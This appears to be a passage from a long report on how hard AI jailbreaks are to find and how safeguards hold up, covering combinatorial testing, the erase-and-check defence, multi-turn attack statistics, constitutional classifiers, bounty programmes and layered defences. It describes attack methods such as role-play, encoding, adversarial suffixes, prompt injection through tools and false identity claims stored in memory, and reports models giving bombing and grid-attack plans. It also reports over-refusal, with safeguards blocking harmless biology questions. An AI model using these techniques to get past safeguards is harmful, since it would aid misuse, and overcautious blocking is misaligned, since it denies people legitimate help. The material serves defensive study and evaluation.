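Random sampling is not the only way to deal with 67 techniques. If each could be switched on or off independently, there would be

$$2^{67} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{20}$$

combinations. But there are only $67 \times 66 / 2 = 2{,}211$ pairs of techniques. Each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), and a single test covers one setting of every pair at the same time.

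Ten tests are enough to cover every on/off combination for every pair of techniques. One test has every technique off. Each technique is on in five of the other nine tests, with a different set of five for each technique. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, so there are enough sets for all 67 techniques. Any two techniques are on together at least once, because two sets of five chosen from nine tests must overlap. Each is also on without the other at least once, because their sets are the same size but not identical. The test with everything off covers the case where both are off.

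Engineers have used this method, called combinatorial testing, on ordinary software for decades. It relies on what *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the interaction rule. NIST studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that all or nearly all involved between one and six factors. For instance, a program might fail only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. Most failures needed just one or two conditions, but NIST warns that testing pairs isn't enough because many others need more than two.

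Even covering groups of six techniques is feasible. There are about 100 million ways to choose six out of 67, and each group has 64 on-off settings. About 1,450 random tests would miss fewer than one of these settings on average, so at least one set of 1,450 tests misses none. If the interaction rule held for jailbreaks, a tester could try fewer than 1,500 combinations instead of $10^{20}$.

FAR.AI's techniques can't be combined freely, because an attack can have only one core strategy and one transformation. Testing each of the 23 strategies with each of the 18 transformation options takes at least $23 \times 18 = 414$ tests, if all the pairings are valid. That is fewer than the 1,000 random tests FAR.AI ran, which by a rough calculation would have left about 35 of the pairings untested.

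#### Why jailbreaks strain the rule

Combinatorial testing needs each factor to have a few distinct values. According to LogiGear Magazine, testers have to reduce factors with a very large range of values to a handful. For altitude, they might choose zero, a typical height and the maximum. "Role-play" can't be reduced in a similar way because its wording matters. One story may work where another fails, so a test of "role-play with a false claim of authority" covers only one version of that attack. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they found, since developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

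Order also matters. Five techniques can appear in 120 orders, and a model may refuse a request at the start of a conversation but comply after ten friendly messages. A list of on-off settings doesn't capture order. Testers can add it as another factor, but this increases the number of tests.

A software bug usually appears as soon as two or three specific conditions are met, but many jailbreak techniques seem to make success only a little more likely, so an attack may need seven of them to succeed. An attacker can also combine techniques deliberately, whereas the failures behind the interaction rule mostly occurred when people were trying to use the software normally. Even for ordinary software, slides from 2012 on a NASA site say that more empirical work is needed on how many factors failures involve.

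FAR.AI's results give the rule some support on weak models. If about one random combination in 16 defeats Grok, success can't depend on a long list of exact settings, because random search would almost never find them. If each technique appeared half the time, requiring just four of them would already lower the success rate to one in 16. There is no similar evidence for the models that resisted, and their remaining jailbreaks may well need many techniques or unusual wording.

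### Where exhaustive checking works

In one narrow case, a defender can cover every attack in an extremely large set. Automated searches sometimes find a string of apparent nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model answer it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a defence against such strings called erase-and-check.

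It starts with a filter that labels a piece of text harmful or safe. Suppose the filter recognises "explain how to open a stranger's bicycle lock" as harmful, but a thief adds three nonsense words that make the filter label it safe. Counting each word as one token, erase-and-check would handle the message like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole message. It finds nothing wrong.
2. Erase the last word and run the filter again, then do the same with the last two words erased.
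3. Erase the last three words. What remains is the original request, which the filter recognises.
4. Block the message, because the filter has flagged at least one version of it.

The defender doesn't know how many tokens the thief added, so the procedure erases tokens from the end one at a time, up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 20, it checks the full message and 20 shortened versions. These 21 checks cover all of the more than $10^{100}$ possible endings of up to 20 tokens. So few are enough because the defender only has to try every way of undoing the change, and there are far fewer of those than ways of making it.

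Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If $P$ is a harmful prompt drawn from some collection and $\alpha$ is any added ending of at most $d$ tokens, then

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check flags } P + \alpha] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

The defender can therefore learn how well the defence works under attack by testing the filter only on plain harmful prompts. Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92 per cent of 520 such prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that the researchers trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test. The guarantee does not hold without the erasing. An automated attack then cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

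#### The cost of a wider guarantee

The attacker may put the nonsense somewhere other than the end. If it is a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a message of 100, there are 1,811 texts to check. If the extra tokens can be scattered, the defender has to try erasing every possible set of them. For up to three tokens in a message of 100, this requires

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751$$

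checks. For up to six it would be about 1.3 billion. In the researchers' own tests, the small classifier took 0.32 seconds per prompt when it erased up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when it erased up to six.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false positive. If a filter wrongly flags one text in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will block about 2 per cent of harmless messages after 21 checks and practically all of them after 166,751. In practice the errors are related, and Kumar and colleagues reduced false positives by training the small classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts. The defence against endings of up to 20 tokens still blocked 2 to 3 per cent of safe prompts. Anthropic set its classifier to refuse about one ordinary conversation in 1,000, though the two figures are for different kinds of text.

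A defender can save time by checking only some of the shortened versions. In one experiment, checking a random 30 per cent of them caught over 90 per cent of the attacks. That may be sensible for a product, but it gives up the guarantee, because an attack can get through if the version that would expose it isn't in the sample.

#### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords a request and the filter doesn't recognise the new wording, erasing tokens won't restore the original. The guarantee also doesn't cover requests that are written in code or another language, spread over several messages, or lengthened by more tokens than the limit. Nor does it cover the 8 per cent of harmful prompts that the Llama 2 filter missed even with no tokens added.

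Most attacks in recorded cases of misuse fall outside it. In the espionage campaign, for example, no shortened version of the hackers' harmless-looking messages would have contained the forbidden request.

Kumar and colleagues suggest future work on certificates for attacks that change the harmful prompt itself. Some earlier certified methods for text classifiers allow an attacker to replace words with synonyms from a fixed list. Synonym replacement is only a small part of paraphrase, but if each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are already $5^{20}$ versions of the sentence, or nearly 100 trillion. A guarantee for paraphrase in general would first need an exact definition of which texts mean the same thing, which nobody has.

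Exhaustive checking is therefore most useful as one of several safeguards. It can remove a whole class of low-effort, automated attacks, so testers can spend their time on the classes that no certificate covers.

### What makes the space larger

#### Longer conversations

Suppose an attacker can choose among five tactics for each of ten messages. That gives $5^{10}$ sequences, or nearly ten million, not counting differences in wording. The attacker can use more messages if the model can read longer conversations.

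In May 2026 Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 commercial models. The tests included roughly 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2 per cent with single prompts to 11.2 per cent in conversations. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro from about 18 to 73 per cent. In the conversations, the attackers also adjusted their messages to the model's replies, so the figures don't separate the effects of length and adaptation.

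All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. A conversation can consist of a single message, so allowing more messages can't hurt an attacker who chooses well. Cisco's conversations must therefore have used different attacks from its single prompts, and the Nova models happened to resist those better. An attack success rate is an average over the attacks someone chose, so it can fall even as the space of possible attacks grows.

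Settings also add to the tester's job. When Cisco switched on one Grok model's reasoning mode, which makes it work through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell by 45 percentage points. A tester who checked only that mode would have badly underestimated how often attacks succeed without it. A product with ten on/off settings has 1,024 configurations to consider.

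#### Images, tools and memory

Each new medium gives an attacker another way to deliver the same request. The number of possible images is enormous, but they may increase the effective size of the attack space only a little. If a safeguard reliably converts any writing in an image to text and checks that text, it treats a picture of a sentence the same way as the sentence itself. But when a safeguard reads only typed text, every request it blocks in that form may work as a picture. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that filters process text taken from images and decode common encodings.

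Tools are harder to contain because they let in material that the user didn't type, including prompt injections. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests by the company Gray Swan, attackers using prompt injection with up to 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and one of Nvidia's open models 94.3 per cent of the time. A user can also plant a jailbreak in the material that tools let in. Developers who connect to a model directly can often also write its standing instructions, or make up earlier turns in which the model seems to have complied. Someone using an ordinary chat window usually can't, so the same model can have a much larger attack space in one product than in another.

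If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, its response to a prompt may depend on something a user wrote weeks earlier, so tests no longer all start from the same point. Bandcampro's false claim to be a security tester carried over between Gemini sessions in this way. Trying the same prompts on a new account only shows how the assistant responds without that history. To test an assistant with memory, the tester has to choose a history as well as a prompt, and there are far more histories than prompts. A developer can shrink the attack space again by clearing the notes after each session or by keeping claims about the user's identity out of them, but customers then lose some of the convenience of memory.

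## Whether hardened safeguards hold against attackers who adapt

FAR.AI chose its combinations of techniques before the test began and didn't change them in response to the models' answers. After a refusal, real attackers can reword the request, switch techniques or spend hours working out which part of the message triggered a classifier. A safeguard that stops every attack on a fixed list may do much worse against an attacker who adapts.

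Pessimists expect attackers who adapt to win, because researchers keep breaking the jailbreak defences that other researchers announce. Optimists accept this record but argue that defences still help by making jailbreaks harder. If a jailbreak that used to take ten minutes now takes a specialist a day, most people who would like to misuse the model will give up. The two sides could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether defences are working. They differ over how fast jailbreaking is getting harder, for which requests, and whether the most dangerous attackers can still manage it.

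### Classifiers trained on a written constitution

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make jailbreaking harder. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the system should block and allow. For chemistry, the list might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent and allow questions about how pesticides break down in soil. A language model writes large numbers of example prompts and answers covering both forbidden and allowed content. Software then translates the examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers.

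The defender can therefore adapt too. When somebody finds a new technique, the company can add it to the rewriting step, generate new examples and retrain, without waiting to collect real cases of misuse. The examples of permitted content reduce false positives, since a classifier trained only on weapons questions tends to block anything that mentions a toxin.

Anthropic tested prototype classifiers by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for a real product. A revised version raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.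 In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86 per cent without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the revised system. Over an estimated 3,700 hours of work, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers had found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of work on the earlier version, which was more restrictive.

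The successor, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, combines the exchange classifier with the probe on the guarded model's internal state, which needs almost no computing power. The finished system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an exchange classifier that checks every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

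This is the optimists' strongest evidence. Between the two versions, false positives fell by more than four fifths while resistance seems to have held or improved, whereas security measures usually become more expensive and annoying as they get stronger. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own system, using forbidden questions it had selected, and outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version that had survived 569,000 queries in the bounty programme.

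### The safety margin on Fable 5

A developer can also make jailbreaks harder by blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says the one on Claude Fable 5 was much larger than in any previous launch.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and a plain request for a cyberattack scores 75. If the system blocks everything above 60, a disguise that lowers the score by 20 points gets the request through at 55. If the system blocks everything above 40, the same disguise fails, and the attacker needs one that lowers the score by at least 35 points. A disguise that lowers the score by only a few points can still get through a request that would have scored 45, but requests in this margin just above the threshold are mostly innocent. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind Fable's suspension only got through requests in the margin.

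The margin also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 60. When the system blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is less annoying than a flat refusal, but users don't get the model they chose.

Published false-positive rates can understate how much safeguards obstruct legitimate users. A rate of 0.05 per cent is one conversation in 2,000. If one conversation in 2,000 is about virology, a system could block every virologist and still have that rate. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, measures the problem more directly with its BioTIER benchmark. The benchmark's 542 biology prompts fall into three groups: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict for everyone, topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and harmless topics that everybody should be able to discuss.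 The harmless group includes questions close to the boundary. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of harmless prompts in October 2026, rising to 57 per cent in early November.

Most of the other models barely changed over that month. But the jump is a problem for anyone relying on an old safety test, because developers can change a model's safeguards after release without changing its name. A change that helps biologists might also help an attacker, and finding out requires a new test.

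### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI has the clearest evidence that jailbreaking now takes more effort. It asked expert red-teamers to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system because a publicly known technique worked. The later one took them more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI puts the increase at about 40-fold and expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

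If the expert charged $150 an hour, their time would cost $25 for the earlier system and a little over $1,000 for the later one. The higher price would deter most people who are only curious and many who are malicious, but a state-sponsored group like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign could easily pay it. An attacker without a budget would also have to find an expert willing to help, which could be harder than finding the money.

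The comparison involves only two systems, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. Also, once somebody has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, another person can copy it in a minute. The difficulty of finding it therefore protects the public only while the finder keeps it private. After it is shared, others can use it until the developer fixes it.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its report. It says these jailbreaks extracted policy-violating information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks usually spoil the answers, at least when experts do the jailbreaking. AISI cautions that getting a model to comply isn't a measure of risk, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

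#### Uneven progress

Most of the improvement AISI observed was in safeguards against biological misuse on a few systems. Its testers found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests, and some recent systems still failed against basic techniques that anyone could look up. Protection varies by subject partly because developers build some classifiers for a single subject, and partly because a strict filter on questions about pathogens inconveniences fewer users than one on a subject like computer code.

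*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, found a similarly wide gap between developers. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96 per cent against a small model from the French company Mistral. Across all the models, requests with no jailbreak succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time, so attackers had little resistance to overcome in many of them.

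AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition worked on them. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the classifier guarding it can't. AISI attributes most of the differences in resistance to how much effort each developer puts into its safeguards.

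The weaker developers have room to catch up. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some developer already uses each defence in the standard in a product. But for now, attackers can choose among models, so the difficulty of misusing AI is closer to that of breaking the weakest capable model than the strongest.

### Defences that failed

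The strongest evidence for the pessimists is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the 12.

This makes it hard to trust any claim of near-perfect resistance that rests on a fixed list of attacks. The inventors weren't necessarily careless or dishonest, but they tested their defences against attacks that were designed before those defences existed, and so weren't designed to get around them.

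The result is weaker evidence about how much effort it takes to break a defence. A success rate doesn't measure that effort, and a defence that eventually fails nine times out of ten might still have taken somebody weeks to beat. The 12 defences were also mostly research proposals rather than commercial products with several layers. The optimists' claim is about systems like Anthropic's, which a company has put far more effort into than a typical academic team could.

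Those systems have failed too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

#### The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations on the same model and found that none worked as a universal jailbreak. These findings can both be true, because FAR.AI tested known techniques in fixed combinations, and someone who studied how the system responded could have found something that wasn't among them. The reported jailbreak was for help with cyberattacks, which FAR.AI also tested, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the different results.

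If the report is right, GPT-5.6 Sol had a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI never denied. The finding would not refute the cost estimate of more than $14,200, because that estimate applies only to random search. How much it weakens the optimists' view depends on how much time and skill the discovery took. A jailbreak that took a leading specialist a month would fit their view quite well, but one that an amateur found in an evening would be a serious problem for it.

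#### A covert test by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested the four most popular chatbots. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes the results, which the GAO published in November 2026. The investigators used the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available that spring. They asked two chatbots for help planning a bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid.

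All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators then used familiar kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, encoding, disguise and gradual steering, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. The GAO doesn't say which chatbot produced which plan.

These times aren't comparable with AISI's, because the GAO's investigators wanted one plan and AISI's experts wanted a technique that worked on many requests. But the two results are consistent, because neither of the GAO's scenarios was biological and the investigators were probably working where the safeguards are weaker. A city's police therefore can't infer much about safeguards against bomb-making requests from a developer's strong results on biology.

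Safeguards for biology are uneven too. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got past the filters on major chatbots within five messages and obtained information about biological weapons. The highest success rate was 88 per cent, but this was the weakest result in the test, so it is compatible with seven hours of expert work on the strongest system.

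### Many tries against the newest models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and organises public attacks on them, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For 54 models, it gives the chance that a single attempt, in one message or a longer conversation, breaks the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

| Model | Chemical misuse (% of attempts) | Biological misuse (% of attempts) |
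|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These are low rates, but few attackers stop after one attempt. If every try against GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.9 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a

$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^{50} \approx 77\%$$

chance of at least one break in 50 tries. The real figure is probably lower because requests differ in difficulty, although an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. iAfrica reports Gray Swan's own finding, which is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

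Gray Swan's results from a public contest support the same conclusion. Over 12 days in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 anonymous models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3 per cent of attempts, but that is still more than 600 breaks if the messages were spread about evenly over the models.

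A break in the tracker or the contest gives an attacker much less than a universal jailbreak would. Someone planning a biological attack would need dozens of correct answers, and one success in 50 tries supplies only one. The rates are therefore better evidence of whether the safeguards have gaps than of whether an attacker could get past them often enough to complete a whole project. Gray Swan also has some commercial interest in the results. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

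### What developers add because refusals may fail

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists five practices developers use: removing dangerous material from training data, training models to refuse, monitoring use, controlling who gets access, and testing models before release.

Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 100, and a classifier misses one in 100, then only one in 10,000 gets past both, provided that the failures are independent. Often they aren't, and an adaptive attacker looks for a disguise that defeats both safeguards. If the same disguise works on both, the combined rate is still one in 100.

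When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, a second layer of safeguards made up for a weakness in the model itself. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, though earlier OpenAI models had refused them in the same kind of test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that every version with the full set of safeguards refused all such requests. Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed that it was relying on the classifiers alone for those requests. SecureBio reported its early findings on 30 October and on 6 November received updated versions, which refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

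#### Monitoring and account bans

An attacker searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and the developer can look for those failures. Suppose each try has a 2 per cent chance of success and the developer bans an account after ten tries. The chance of success per account is about 18 per cent, so the attacker will need five or six accounts on average. At $4 each, the grey-market price that Mascellino reports for a key to Claude, the accounts would cost only about $22. Bans are a much stronger safeguard where opening an account requires a verified identity or a long wait.

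Monitoring has a better chance against long projects. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI's finding that someone using a model to develop a biological weapon would probably need to keep asking questions for weeks or months. A monitor with only a 5 per cent chance of detecting such a project each day would still detect 95 per cent of projects that lasted 60 days. This reasoning is sound for one person using one account, but it fails when the attacker spreads the work over several accounts or AI companies, or needs only an afternoon, as in many cyberattacks.

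For its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research projects, according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. Most were ordinary civilian science. The count excludes any projects that Anthropic failed to connect to those institutions.

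#### Restricted access

A developer can withhold a model's most dangerous abilities from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. For its middle group of prompts, SecureBio assumes a similar arrangement in biology, in which verified researchers can discuss topics that other users can't.

Restricting access is probably the most effective layer against adaptive attackers, since a person who can't send the model a message can't jailbreak it. But it also shuts out many legitimate users, and the company has to decide who deserves trust. People also get around the restrictions. The Western Journal quotes Anthropic as saying that some researchers linked to states of concern "routinely evade our access controls".

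#### Bounties and rapid patching

A bounty programme pays people who report jailbreaks, so that the developer learns of them before criminals do. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened one on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws, and said it was setting up a team to watch for reports at all hours.

Developers need to fix jailbreaks quickly because they spread. If a posted jailbreak attracts 100 new users a day, about 200 people will have used it if the developer fixes it in two days, compared with about 3,000 if the fix takes a month. But quick fixes tend to be narrow. A classifier trained on one technique may miss the same idea in a different form, and an adaptive attacker will start by trying variants. Broader fixes take longer and usually block more harmless requests.

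#### Filtering the training data

The other layers are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous material it has learned. Data filtering removes that material before pretraining, with the aim of leaving no dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. AISI reports early evidence that filtering can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it's still unclear how precise or effective the method is.

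Filtering training data works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. It is much less suited to preventing hacking, because breaking into software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed, or get it from a document that the user pastes into the prompt.

#### Once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer, outside the developer's control. AISI found that its testers could jailbreak open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones.

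| Safeguard | Use against an adaptive attacker | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops plain requests and some jailbreaks | Users can train it away cheaply |
| Classifiers | Make jailbreaks take longer to find | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring and bans | Limit repeated tries and long projects | The developer gets no data and has no accounts to close |
| Restricted access | Keeps most attackers away | No longer possible |
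| Bounties and patches | Shorten the life of a jailbreak | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Data filtering | Leaves less to extract | Still helps, unless users train the knowledge back in |

So even perfect safeguards on closed models only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. Open models are between four and eight months behind closed ones, according to AISI's figures. AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare.

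Much of that preparation has nothing to do with language models. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, proposed nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including screening customers who buy biological materials and responding faster to outbreaks. It argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a state or a well-funded group is more likely to be deterred by the chance of getting caught. Several of the measures would be much less effective if the United States adopted them alone.

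### What a quiet bounty programme shows

Suppose a developer offers a reward for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it. If skilled attackers need $T$ hours on average to find one, and discoveries happen at random, the chance that $H$ hours of work produce none is

$$e^{-H/T}$$

Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. For that result, this calculation rules out any $T$ below about 570 hours with 95 per cent confidence. But it assumes that every hour of testing was equally skilled. If only one hour in 20 came from somebody capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the test included only 85 useful hours, and $T$ could be as low as 28 hours.

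Gray Swan's contest suggests that skill is very uneven. Only 1,179 of its 4,508 participants produced any breaks, and they averaged more than 130 each. A bounty programme could attract thousands of people like the other 3,329 and go months without a reported break.

The reward also affects how much effort people put into finding jailbreaks. A specialist who thinks that 100 hours of work would give a 10 per cent chance at $30,000 expects to earn $30 an hour, and may have better offers. Gray Swan put $300,000 into prizes when it relaunched its contest (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), which probably draws more effort than a single prize that hardly anyone expects to win. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may also prefer to sell it, use it or keep it for later, and some researchers refuse to sign the confidentiality terms that many programmes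 require.

How long the public has had access also matters. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The model had been out for three weeks, but the public could use it for only the first three days. Experts were testing it during the suspension that followed, so the announcement was some evidence of robustness, but much weaker evidence than three weeks of public attacks would have provided.

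If a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the developer can make that result more informative by publishing how many people took part, how long they worked and how much they could earn. It could also borrow a method from software testing, in which managers plant known bugs and count how many the testers find. If the developer secretly weakened the safeguards in ten places and the bounty hunters found nine, their failure to find a universal jailbreak elsewhere would be fairly good evidence that the safeguards are strong. If they found only one of the ten, that failure would mostly reflect their own lack of skill or effort.
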